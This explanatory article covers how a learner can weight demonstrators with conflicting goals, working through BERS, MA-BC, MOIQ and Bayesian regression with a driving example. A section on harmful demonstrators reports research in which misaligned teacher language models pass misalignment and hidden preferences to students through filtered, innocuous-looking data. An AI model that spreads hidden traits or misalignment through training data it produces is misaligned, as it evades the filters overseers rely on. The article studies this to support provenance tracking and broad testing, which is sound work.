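# Learning from demonstrators with conflicting goals: how to weight them for a new task

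## Several demonstrators, several goals, one new task

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of people or other programs doing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car or moving a robot arm. Researchers have often assumed a single demonstrator with a single goal, but real collections of recordings often come from several demonstrators, whose goals may differ.

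A company that wants to train a car for a new route might have recordings from a dozen drivers who were heading for different places. Some kept a long gap to the car in front, others were in a hurry, and a few had only just passed their test. In *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2021) use a similar example and warn that relying on drivers whose goals do not fit the new task can lead to unintended or dangerous behaviour. Their method, BERS, trains the learner mostly on the demonstrators whose estimated goals are closest to the new task's goal.

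A demonstrator is any person or program whose recorded behaviour the learner can use, and the target task is the new task that the learner must do well. The learner gives each demonstrator a share of its training, between 0 and 1, called the demonstrator weight. These weights are hard to set when no demonstrator was pursuing exactly the goal of the target task.

### Goals as reward functions

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and the traffic around it. An *action* is what the driver does there, such as braking. The action leads to a next state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the step earns a *reward*, which is a number. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *return* of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects,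 with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *Regret* is the return it loses by following some other policy.

In these terms, a goal is a reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that competent drivers can list what matters to them, such as following distance, speed and staying away from the kerb, but cannot write down a formula for driving well. Abbeel and Ng therefore describe each state by a few *features* and treat the goal as a list of *reward coefficients*, w, that set how much each feature counts. The reward is the sum of the features, each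 multiplied by its coefficient. Since the return is a discounted sum of rewards, it can be calculated the same way from the discounted totals of the features. Anyone who has those totals for a recording can score it under any such goal.

Two features are enough for a working example. Let *speed* be the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, and *safety* the gap to the car ahead as a fraction of a fully safe gap, so that both run from 0 to 1. (A destination could enter as a third feature, equal to 1 on arrival at a given address.) A hurried driver has coefficients of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety. A cautious driver has 0.2 and 0.8. Each drives in a way that suits their own goal:

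| Recording | Average speed | Average safety | Reward per step, hurried goal | Reward per step, cautious goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried driver | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Cautious driver | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

Over a long drive with γ = 0.9, these become returns of 7.8 and 4.2. If those are the only two ways to drive, choosing the worse one gives a regret of 3.6. A demonstrator is *aligned* if their goal ranks behaviours in nearly the same order as the target task does. The hurried driver is aligned with a target that mostly rewards speed.

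### What a learner can do with a recording

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy the actions. In behavioural cloning, the learner treats the driver's action in each recorded state as the correct one. Engineers used this method for lane-following in ALVINN, an early self-driving system. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a survey of autonomous driving, notes that such a learner can only imitate actions that appear in the data. One would therefore not expect it to do better than the people it copies.

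In some cases, though, a model can outperform every demonstrator it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model which reproduces the average habits of a group never scores above the group's best member. But if the model always picks the action to which it assigns the highest probability, it behaves like a majority vote, and mistakes that only a few members make are outvoted. They trained a chess model on games by players rated at most 1000, and it reached about 1500. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a similar effect with facts. Their model, trained on 100 simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts, answered over 80% of queries correctly. This works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated.

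Both teams also score everyone on one shared reward, a won game or a true fact. Drivers with different goals have no such shared reward. The hurried driver leaves short gaps on purpose, so outvoting that choice with the cautious driver's wouldn't correct a mistake, and a vote between their goals favours whichever has more drivers. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) argue in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* that copying the two together can produce a car that is fast in some states and cautious in others and serves neither goal.

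In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner infers a reward function from the observed behaviour and then searches for a policy that does well on it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as learning "why" the demonstrator acts, rather than copying "how". A learner that knows the demonstrator's goal can find better ways to achieve it. For linear rewards, a theorem in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) guarantees that the learner outperforms the demonstrator if the demonstrator is far enough from optimal, the error in the inferred reward is small enough, and the learner's policy visits nearly the same states as the optimal policy.

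"Better" in that theorem means better by the demonstrator's own goal, so a learner that does better than its demonstrator can still do worse by a conflicting goal. Suppose that IRL recovers the hurried driver's coefficients exactly and the learner finds a still more hurried way to drive, with speed 1.0 and safety 0.1. The reward per step rises from 0.78 to 0.82 by the hurried goal but falls from 0.42 to 0.28 by the cautious goal, which makes the learner less useful than its demonstrator for a cautious target task.

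Some recordings also contain the reward that followed each action. Learning from these is called reinforcement learning from demonstrations, and it is the setting of BERS. Gimelfarb and colleagues say the aim is to improve on the demonstrator rather than mimic them. This is plausible because the learner can use the recorded rewards to see which actions led to high reward and which did not, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

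### A different goal, less skill or a different body

Suppose one more recording arrives, with an average speed of 0.3 and an average safety of 0.9. The most obvious explanation is that the driver cares about safety, in which case her goal differs from that of a target task that rewards speed. She may instead have wanted to get there fast but been too nervous to overtake. Then she has the right goal but lacks skill, meaning the ability to achieve her own goal, whatever it is. Or she may have both the right goal and the skill, but was driving a van that could go no faster.

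Alignment concerns only the goal, but each of the three cases needs a different remedy. A learner should give little weight to a driver with the wrong goal. It can still learn the nervous driver's goal, as long as it does not copy how she drives. It should keep the van driver's goal but drop the speed limit that the van imposed.

Robotics has well-documented cases of the last kind. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied competent operators who had to steer a robot arm with a joystick, switching modes to control different axes. Their demonstrations were slow and jerky, although they were pursuing the right goal. The robot took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task when it copied them, but 12 seconds when it inferred a reward for progress towards the goal, ignored the operators' actions and explored for itself. Human demonstrators may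 also depend on touch and perception that the robot does not have, and *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports that sets of entirely successful demonstrations can differ substantially in how well a robot learns from them.

It is easy to mistake one of these for another because behaviour depends on both what someone wants and how they pursue it, and a recording shows only the behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a "planner", and show that some planner connects any reward function to any policy. For example, a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed policy is compatible with every reward function. This holds even when the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, so more data does not help. Preferring simple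 explanations does not help either, because a driver who wants safety and expertly pursues it is about as simple to describe as one who wants danger and expertly does the opposite of what she wants. The learner therefore has to assume something about the planner, for example that people mostly choose what serves their goal.

Recorded rewards avoid part of this problem. For the driving recorded above, a driver with the cautious goal would have logged 0.78 per step. The nervous driver and the van driver, if they share the hurried goal, would both have logged 0.42. The rewards depend on the goal and on what happened, so for the same driving, the driver's competence doesn't change them.

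### Why the learner needs evidence about the target

Suppose the company has worked out the goals of both the hurried and the cautious driver perfectly, but knows nothing about what the new route demands. Can it tell which driver to trust?

The company cannot determine the right weights from the recordings alone, because the recordings are the same whether the target task rewards speed or safety. Any rule that uses only the recordings must therefore give the same weights in both cases. Let *a* be the hurried driver's weight, and let the car drive the hurried way with probability *a* and the cautious way otherwise. The expected regret is 3.6 × (1 − *a*) if the target task rewards speed and 3.6 × *a* if it rewards safety. Moving *a* away from 0.5 lowers the expected regret in one case and raises it by the same amount in the other. Setting *a* = 0.5 makes it 1.8 in both cases, which is a reasonable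 hedge but does not rank the drivers.

Ranking the recordings by reward does not solve the problem. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes giving higher weight to demonstrations that obtain higher rewards, which makes sense when all the demonstrators share a goal. Here each driver earned 0.78 per step, measured against their own goal, so the two tie.

Demonstrators' goals can be more directly opposed. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng recorded two minutes of a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first, and two minutes of a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Their algorithm assigned collisions a coefficient of −0.0767 for the nice driver and +0.2340 for the nasty one. The signs agree on the five other features they list, which record the lane or the side of the road. They caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the coefficients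 themselves, so the signs are only suggestive. Anyone would choose the nice driver for a real road because they already know that collisions are bad, but neither recording contains that information.

Such knowledge can stand in for evidence about the target. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that knowing whether each feature is good or bad is enough to find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. This would settle the choice between nice and nasty, but not between hurried and cautious, since both of those drivers like speed and safety. One could instead assume that the target resembles the average of the demonstrators' goals. With nine hurried drivers and one cautious one, that average is 0.74 on speed and 0.26 on safety. It favors speed because more of the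 recordings are hurried, which is a poor reason to prioritize speed if the new route passes a school.

da Silva (2009), in *Learning from Disagreeing Demonstrators*, built a whole scheme on an assumption of this kind. A married couple is teaching a robot to drive their children to school, and one parent drives aggressively while the other is too passive. Both demonstrate. The robot then drives in simulation and both parents criticise it, and each criticism raises or lowers the robot's confidence in the recorded actions it has just used, in proportion to that parent's reputation. A reputation goes up when the parent's criticism led to a better drive and down when it led to a worse one. To judge "better" without knowing what either parent wants, da Silva assumes they agree that fewer crashes are better and that shorter rides are better, though not on how to trade one against the other. A drive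 then counts as an improvement if it is better on one score and no worse on the other.

However, the parents disagree about how to trade a shorter ride against fewer crashes. If a criticism makes the ride shorter but crashes more frequent, the rule records neither an improvement nor a decline and leaves the reputation unchanged. The hurried and cautious recordings in the table differ in this way. The paper has no experiments, so how often a robot would get stuck like this is an open question.

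For trade-offs, then, the learner needs *target evidence*, meaning information about the target task's own goal. It comes in several kinds:

- Observed rewards: the learner tries actions in the target task and records what they earn.
- Trusted demonstrations: someone known to share the target goal records a few drives.
- Rankings: a person puts several drives in order, from best to worst for the new task.
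- Critiques: a person marks the learner's own attempts as good or bad.
- Stated preferences: a person gives some of the reward coefficients, or limits on them.

Trusted demonstrations still need care. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students driving in a simulator. The students later rode as passengers in cars with different driving styles, without being told that one was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, and mostly believed that the style they preferred was theirs. The study was small and its participants were mostly young drivers, but it suggests that even a recording of the car's future owner can point to the wrong goal.

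Research on the problem goes back at least to 2009, the year of da Silva's paper. Argall, Browning and Veloso's *Automatic weight learning for multiple data sources when learning from demonstration* (2009) had a robot learn how much to rely on each of several teachers of unequal reliability, a question more about skill than about goals. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) extended IRL to several demonstrators and inferred a separate goal for each. BERS added the comparison with a target in 2021. Gimelfarb and colleagues accept that choosing among demonstrators with different goals requires some interaction with the new task or prior knowledge of it. Their learner starts with no target data and collects observed rewards as it goes.

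## Pooling the demonstrations or keeping them apart

Before estimating anyone's goal, the company has to decide whether to merge its dozen sets of recordings and train one policy on everything, or train a separate policy for each driver. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues studied this choice for learners that copy actions. They found that merging can produce bad driving no matter how much data the company has, while separating the drivers can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

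### Why a pooled copy can serve no one

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues score each objective separately instead of adding the scores into one reward, so a policy has one return for speed and another for safety. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of all Pareto-optimal policies, which can make different trade-offs. The hurried and cautious drivers can both be on the front, since one is faster and the other is safer.

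Suppose there is also a steady way to drive, looking far ahead and rarely braking, that averages 0.7 for both speed and safety. It earns 0.7 per step under either driver's goal, less than the 0.78 each driver already earns, so neither drives this way and no recording shows it.

The company now merges equal amounts of data from the two drivers and trains a copier on the result. Where the drivers disagree, the copier imitates each of them about half the time. If its speed and safety are the averages of theirs, both are 0.6, and the steady way is better on both. The pooled copy is therefore the wrong choice for anyone who values speed and safety, whatever trade-off they prefer, whereas a copy of the hurried driver would suit someone in a hurry.

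Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that the loss from pooling can be large, using a task with one state and three actions. The first action earns 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second. The second action does the reverse, and the third earns 5/6 on both. One demonstrator always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, and both are Pareto-optimal. A copier trained on equal amounts of each takes each of these two actions half the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 per step on each objective. The third action would have earned 1/3 more per step on both, so the copier loses a return of 1/(3(1 − γ)) on each objective. At γ = 0.9 that is 3.3, where the highest possible return is 10. More data cannot help, because the copier already reproduces its data perfectly. Both demonstrators would stay Pareto-optimal if the third action earned any amount below 1, so the loss at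 γ = 0.9 can come close to 5.

Changing the proportions does not solve the problem. If the hurried driver supplies a share *a* of the data, the copy averages 0.3 + 0.6*a* for speed and 0.9 − 0.6*a* for safety, and the steady way beats it on both for any *a* between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the copy avoids losing on both mainly because it resembles one of the drivers. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) reports that, in experiments, policies trained to imitate two datasets merged in varying proportions were often not Pareto-optimal. Demonstrator weights therefore need to do more than set the proportions in which a learner copies people.

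A pooled copy can also do worse than the average of its demonstrators, because it chooses afresh in every state. Picking one driver at random at the start of each trip would give exactly the average. The copier might instead pull out to overtake, as the hurried driver would, and then brake alongside the lorry, as the cautious driver would have done if she had ever been there. The same problem occurs in one of the paper's test environments, a Y-shaped maze. Every step in its 20-cell stem carries a 10% risk of death, and the stem leads to a fork with gold down one branch and a gem down the other. Recordings start from random cells, so a gem-seeker who starts on the gold branch has to walk back through the fork, and the merged data contains examples of walking both ways along the same branch. The copier therefore moves back and forth around the fork and runs the 10% risk again each time it steps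 there.

Pooling demonstrations is safe when the demonstrators' goals are close enough. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show that if one set of reward coefficients makes two demonstrators both optimal, then a policy that takes either one's action in each state is also optimal for those coefficients. The harm comes when no single set of coefficients makes both optimal, so a learner needs some idea of how far apart the goals are before it pools the demonstrations.

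### What full separation costs

Training one policy per driver avoids this failure, because each policy copies someone on the Pareto front. But each driver must then record almost every situation the car could meet, including the many in which all the drivers would do the same thing.

The cost comes from states that are missing from a driver's recordings. Suppose a driver spends a fraction ν of the time in some state. The chance that *N* independent samples all miss it is (1 − ν)ᴺ, and the product ν(1 − ν)ᴺ, which measures how much that gap matters, is never more than 1/(*eN*), where *e* is about 2.718. Adding this up over all the states gives

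expected loss ≤ number of states / (*e*(1 − γ)²*N*).

The factor (1 − γ)² is there because a wrong action in one state can spoil the rest of the drive as well.

With 1,000 states, γ = 0.9 and a tolerable loss of 0.1 (1% of the highest possible return), the standard bound that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues quote for separate copying requires 1,000,000 samples from every driver. That version omits the factor of *e*. Including it lowers the figure to about 368,000, which is fairer to compare with their own method because that method's bound also includes the factor.

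### MA-BC: pool where nobody disagrees

Their method, Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC), merges only the data on which the demonstrators do not conflict:

1. Compare the recordings state by state. A state is disputed if two demonstrators both visited it and took different actions there.
2. Merge all the recordings and delete every example from a disputed state. The remainder is the common data.
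3. For each demonstrator, run behavioural cloning on the common data plus all of that demonstrator's own recordings.

The hurried driver's policy then keeps her short following gaps on the motorway, but it can learn how to stop at a red light from the cautious driver if her own demonstrations include no red lights.

The error bound has one term for each kind of state. Let *N* be the number of samples in the whole pool and *N*ᵢ the number from demonstrator *i*:

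error ≤ *C* × (agreed states) / (*e*(1 − γ)²*N*) + (disputed states) / (*e*(1 − γ)²*N*ᵢ).

If 50 of the 1,000 states are disputed, about 37,000 samples from each driver and about 736,000 × *C* samples in the pool are enough. Twenty drivers with 37,000 samples each would meet both conditions if *C* were 1.

The coverage coefficient, *C*, is the largest ratio, across demonstrators and agreed states, of how often a demonstrator visits a state to how often the whole pool does. It equals 1 when all the drivers spend their time in the agreed states in the same proportions. It equals 2 if there are two drivers with equal amounts of data and one uses a ring road that the other never enters. The bound is then no better than for separate training, because the other driver's recordings don't include the ring road.

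The saving also depends on the number of drivers. With *C* = 1, the error bound gives about 193,000 samples per driver for two drivers and 53,000 for ten, compared with 368,000 for separate training. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns from fixed recordings and returns a policy for each demonstrator can beat these rates by more than a constant factor.

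MA-BC was tested in three grid worlds, with 100 trials in each. A single policy trained to copy the pooled demonstrations never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Separate policies, each trained to copy one demonstrator, did reach it, and MA-BC reached it with less data than they needed.

When data is scarce, MA-BC can copy one demonstrator's actions into a policy meant for another's goal, because the recordings are too few to reveal the conflict. This happened in Deep Sea Treasure, one of these worlds, where a submarine can take a small treasure nearby or spend time travelling to a larger one. One demonstrator saved time and the other sought treasure. With five recordings from each, the policy meant to save time copied the treasure-seeker's actions above four of the cells and steered away from the nearest treasure. The time-saver had not yet visited those states, so MA-BC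 had found no conflict there. With 50 recordings from each, it found the conflict and corrected three of the four.

Driving raises a further difficulty because a car is never in exactly the same state twice. For continuous states, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues treat two states as comparable if they lie within a chosen distance of each other, and pool the actions taken in them if those actions are similar enough. They tried this on a simulated quadcopter with one fast demonstrator and one that saved energy. A larger distance helped when data was scarce, but it also included actions that were wrong for the demonstrator, and extra data did not remove that error. The best distance was smaller with a dataset of 100 than with one of 40. This version has no guarantee, and it relied on knowing how sharply each demonstrator's actions change from one state to the next. The experimenters calculated this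 from the demonstrators' true controllers, but a company with only recordings would have to estimate it.

MA-BC also needs each recording labelled with the driver who made it. If the labels are lost, the learner can try to recover them by linking any two disputed choices in the same trip and treating each linked cluster as one driver. This works for two drivers once there are enough linking trips, but for three or more it requires that no two drivers ever take the same action in a disputed state. A dozen drivers approaching an amber light can only brake or carry on, so many of them will make the same choice, and the method would merge their clusters. Dropping the requirement leads to an NP-hard search problem, which no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case.

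The guarantees also assume that every demonstrator is Pareto-optimal, so they don't cover the nervous driver who wants to go faster but lacks the skill. If she makes a mistake in a state that nobody else visited, MA-BC treats it as common data and trains every policy on it.

### From one policy per driver to a new goal

Even when MA-BC copies every driver correctly, it gives the company a dozen policies and doesn't identify which one suits the new route. There may be none that does. If the target task values speed and safety equally, perfect copies of the hurried and cautious drivers both earn 0.6 per step. The steady way earns 0.7, so choosing either copy gives a regret of 1 over a long drive. MA-BC cannot find the steady way because nobody demonstrated it.

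A learner is more likely to succeed if it knows what the drivers were trying to achieve. *Learning from Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Multi-Objective Inverse Soft-Q Learning (MOIQ), a form of inverse reinforcement learning for demonstrators with different preferences. MOIQ infers a reward for each demonstrator, with a separate value for each objective, and penalises differences between these rewards during training. The hurried and cautious drivers presumably agree about what counts as fast and what counts as safe, but differ in how much they care about each. The penalty pushes the learner towards the part they agree on.

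A learner with a shared reward can apply a preference that no demonstrator had, such as equal coefficients on speed and safety, and search for a policy that does well on it. In the working example, that search could find the steady way. Yang and colleagues report that MOIQ transfers to unseen preferences. It came close to the demonstrators' own performance when every recording was labeled with the demonstrator's preference. It remained competitive when labels were few and noisy, using a second network to predict the missing ones.

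MA-BC pools the drivers' actions, which works only if they behave alike in most states. MOIQ pools the reward instead, so the drivers only have to want the same kinds of thing. That makes MOIQ better suited to a new goal, but someone still has to specify that goal, which takes target evidence. MOIQ's penalty could also distort the rewards if the demonstrators do not share objectives at all. The "nasty" driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator wanted collisions, and pushing that driver's reward towards the others' would make both inaccurate.

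### When a demonstrator's goal is harmful

The worst outcome of pooling so far has been mediocre driving. If some recordings show behaviour that the target task forbids, the learner may learn that behaviour too.

Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, measured this in a simulated navigation task. People recorded 50 aligned demonstrations that followed a safe path to a goal, and 50 imperfect ones that circled the goal without reaching it. Hazards marked out the safe path, and the experimenters counted a violation each time the trained agent touched one. They trained four imitation methods on the 50 imperfect demonstrations plus 10, 25 or 50 of the aligned ones. Two of the methods were designed for data of mixed quality, and their input identified which demonstrations were aligned. Poole and Lee note that even methods of this kind often produce misaligned policies,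 and that the problem gets worse as the share of aligned demonstrations shrinks.

Their remedy was to have a person watch replays of the imperfect recordings and mark actions as good or bad. Training then made the actions marked bad less likely, which cut misalignment by up to 98% across their experiments. In a second set of tasks, with speed limits for simulated walkers, hoppers and swimmers, a program produced the marks from the recorded violations, so the marking missed no violations and was more thorough than a real critic's will be.

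This kind of correction depends on someone seeing what is wrong with a recording. Research on language models since 2025 has found cases where a learner (the "student" model) takes on a trait from its demonstrator (the "teacher" model) even though the recordings look harmless.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a student, built from the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues called the effect *subliminal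 learning*.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary prose could transmit a preference when its meaning was fixed in advance. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The students' preference for the teacher's animal still rose, by 19 points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. When the teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, its students' preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. The effect varied by animal. It was about 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

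Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied harmful behaviour rather than favourite animals. They trained teachers to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and then used these teachers to train students on harmless prompts. They removed any misaligned answers before training the students that learned from the teacher's answers to general prompts. The table gives the share of test responses that were coherent but misaligned, for a version of Llama 3.1. That share was 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the misaligned teachers.

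| How the student learned | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Wrote its own answers, which the teacher scored word by word | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The first row is closest to learning from recordings, since the student sees only what the teacher wrote. The other methods allow the teacher and the data to come from different models. In one test, Askin and colleagues used a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring but took the answers from a model misaligned on summarising sports. The student's misalignment averaged 51.7%, almost the same as the 52.8% it reached with the teacher's own kind of data. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model supplied the answers, it was 12.8%. The kind of data affected how much misalignment the student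 picked up, as the maths column shows, but the teacher largely determined the kind of misalignment. An aligned teacher also brought misaligned students back to nearly their original level.

### How far the hidden effect reaches

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the animal effect to LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect rose and then fell as the researchers enlarged that set, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually disappeared when the test used a different system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before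 training. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Two other studies suggest that the effect reaches further. Askin and colleagues got strong transfer in Llama 3.1, though they used harmful behaviour and ordinary language rather than animals and numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all of a small model's weights instead of using LoRA. It is still unclear why the larger models behaved differently.

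Tang and colleagues also tested how closely related the teacher and student must be. They compared students with a control group trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% did, with a typical increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting parameters and training data order, 19% did, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When they were different model designs, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared origin, but it is far weaker without one.

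On this evidence, the company has little reason to expect hidden traits in recordings of human drivers, who share no parameters with the car. Recordings generated by an earlier version of the company's own driving program are a greater concern, although nearly all of this research is on language models and the numbers may not carry over. MA-BC would pool that program's undisputed actions with everyone else's. If the learner stores a separate action for each state, copying an action in one state cannot affect another. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so harmless-looking data could in principle change its behaviour in other states.

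Filtering the recordings is not enough in that situation, and Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where the data came from and testing the model that produced it. The tests need to be broad, because checking the student only for the teacher's known trait can miss the change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can take on a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

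The data may still hold clues that a human reader would not notice. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took a set of number sequences generated by a model and searched for the instruction that would make that model most likely to produce them. Of the 20 instructions they found, 18 named the animal the teacher preferred. The search sometimes worked even on data that had not changed the student, and some of those students acquired the preference after Hu and colleagues changed the training method. So if a company trains one car on suspect recordings and finds nothing wrong, it has not shown that the recordings are safe for training the next one.

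## Estimating a demonstrator's goal from recorded rewards

To do more than copy the drivers, the company needs to estimate what each one wanted. This is easiest when every record contains the state, the action, the next state and the reward the step earned under the driver's own goal. Working out which features the reward depended on is then a regression problem, like estimating how much a garden adds to the price of a house from past sales.

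Gimelfarb and colleagues compare the rewards of single steps rather than returns, because small differences in reward add up in the return. If the rewards for two goals differ by 0.1 at every step, their returns differ by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9.

### Bayesian linear regression

For each demonstrator, BERS assumes that

reward = φ · w + noise,

where φ is the list of features of one step and w is the demonstrator's list of reward coefficients. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The learner knows neither w nor σ². It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs before it sees any data, and uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a *posterior*, which describes its beliefs afterwards.

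BERS uses a normal-inverse-gamma prior. The noise variance σ² follows an inverse-gamma distribution, which allows only positive values, and for any given σ² the coefficients follow a normal distribution. The posterior then has the same form as the prior, so learning only means updating four quantities:

- μ is the best estimate of the coefficients.
- Λ is the precision, which grows as the records reveal more about the coefficients.
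- α grows with the number of records.
- β grows with the squared error that the features leave unexplained.

Suppose there are *n* records. Let Φ be a table with one row of features per record, let *y* be the list of rewards, and let a subscript 0 mark a prior value. The updates are

Λ = Λ₀ + ΦᵀΦ

μ = Λ⁻¹(Λ₀μ₀ + Φᵀy)

α = α₀ + n/2

β = β₀ + ½(yᵀy + μ₀ᵀΛ₀μ₀ − μᵀΛμ).

The expected noise variance is β/(α − 1). Multiplying it by Λ⁻¹ gives the variance of the coefficients.

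In the simplest case there is one feature, which always equals 1, so the single coefficient is just the average reward. Let the prior be μ = 0, Λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 1, and let the driver log rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 3:

| Records | Λ | μ | α | β | Expected noise variance | Coefficient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 2, 2, 1, 3 | 5 | 1.6 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
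| The same four, ten times over | 41 | 1.95 | 21 | 12.95 | 0.65 | 0.016 |

The prior acts like one extra record with a reward of 0, so the first estimate is 8/5 rather than 8/4. It also inflates the noise estimate. Of the 3.6 in β, 1 is the starting value from the prior, 1 comes from the scatter of the rewards around their average, and 1.6 comes from the gap between that average and the prior mean of 0. With forty records, the prior matters much less.

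The learner also estimates σ², because some drivers' rewards are more predictable than others'. With a fixed σ², every driver with four records would get the same coefficient variance. A driver who logged 0, 4, 0 and 4 also has μ = 1.6, but the coefficient variance is 1.06 instead of 0.36. BERS uses this difference later, when the quadratic programme that sets the demonstrator weights penalises uncertain estimates.

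The last row of the table also shows that the variance can be misleadingly small, because the model assumes that the noise in each record is independent. If a car logs its state ten times a second, forty records may contain hardly more information than four, but the variance still falls from 0.36 to 0.016. A company should therefore thin out its recordings before trusting the variances.

### A driver who always drives the same way

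We can't identify a driver's goal from her recorded rewards if she always drives the same way. The nervous driver has the hurried goal, with coefficients of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety, but she drives at a speed of 0.3 and a safety of 0.9 and earns 0.42 per step. If she does exactly this in all 100 of her records, any pair of coefficients that gives 0.42 for those values fits her data perfectly.

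With a prior of the kind BERS uses, the learner's estimates for the nervous driver are 0.14 for speed and 0.42 for safety, which reverses her priorities. If the other two drivers are just as uniform, the estimates for speed and safety are 0.77 and 0.26 for the hurried driver and 0.26 and 0.77 for the cautious one. The learner therefore places the nervous driver closer to the cautious driver, although she shares the hurried driver's goal.

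The learner is also far too confident. Its standard deviation for her speed coefficient is 0.14, so the true value of 0.8 is almost five standard deviations from its estimate. This happens because the prior ties the uncertainty about the coefficients to the noise variance σ². Her rewards never vary, so the estimated noise shrinks, and the uncertainty about trade-offs she never tried shrinks with it. A prior that kept these separate would avoid the problem, but the exact update equations would no longer hold.

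If she had driven the hurried way in half of the records, the estimates would have been 0.78 and 0.21. A clumsy or experimenting demonstrator can therefore reveal more about a goal than a polished one. In Gimelfarb and colleagues' supply-chain experiment, each demonstrator was a learning program that still added random noise to its actions. Commuters would probably vary their actions much less.

### One encoder, with a head for each task

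In the driving example, someone has already chosen the features. Choosing them is harder in the supply-chain task, where each action consists of 44 numbers, so BERS learns the features with a neural network called an *encoder*. The encoder takes in the details of a step and outputs a list of features. Each demonstrator and the target task have separate regression *heads*, each with its own μ, Λ, α and β. All the heads use the same features.

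The drivers' coefficients are comparable only because they apply to the same features. If each driver had a separate encoder, the first feature might be speed for the hurried driver and safety for the cautious one. Both would then have coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, and their opposed goals would look identical. The features could also differ in scale, and halving a feature doubles its coefficient without changing the goal.

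Even with shared features, the distance between two estimates depends on more than the goals. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) uses the same kind of head on learned features in GLiBRL, a system that adapts to new tasks without demonstrators. The paper shows that if the prior mean is zero, the estimated coefficients are always a weighted sum of the feature lists in the records. This is why the nervous driver's estimate of 0.14 and 0.42 is a multiple of her speed and safety, 0.3 and 0.9. The distance between two estimates therefore measures how much the two sets of records differ, including where each driver went.

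The distances can still be informative. In one of GLiBRL's test environments, a simulated robot has to run at a different target speed in each task. The learned task representations were in order of target speed in all five runs.

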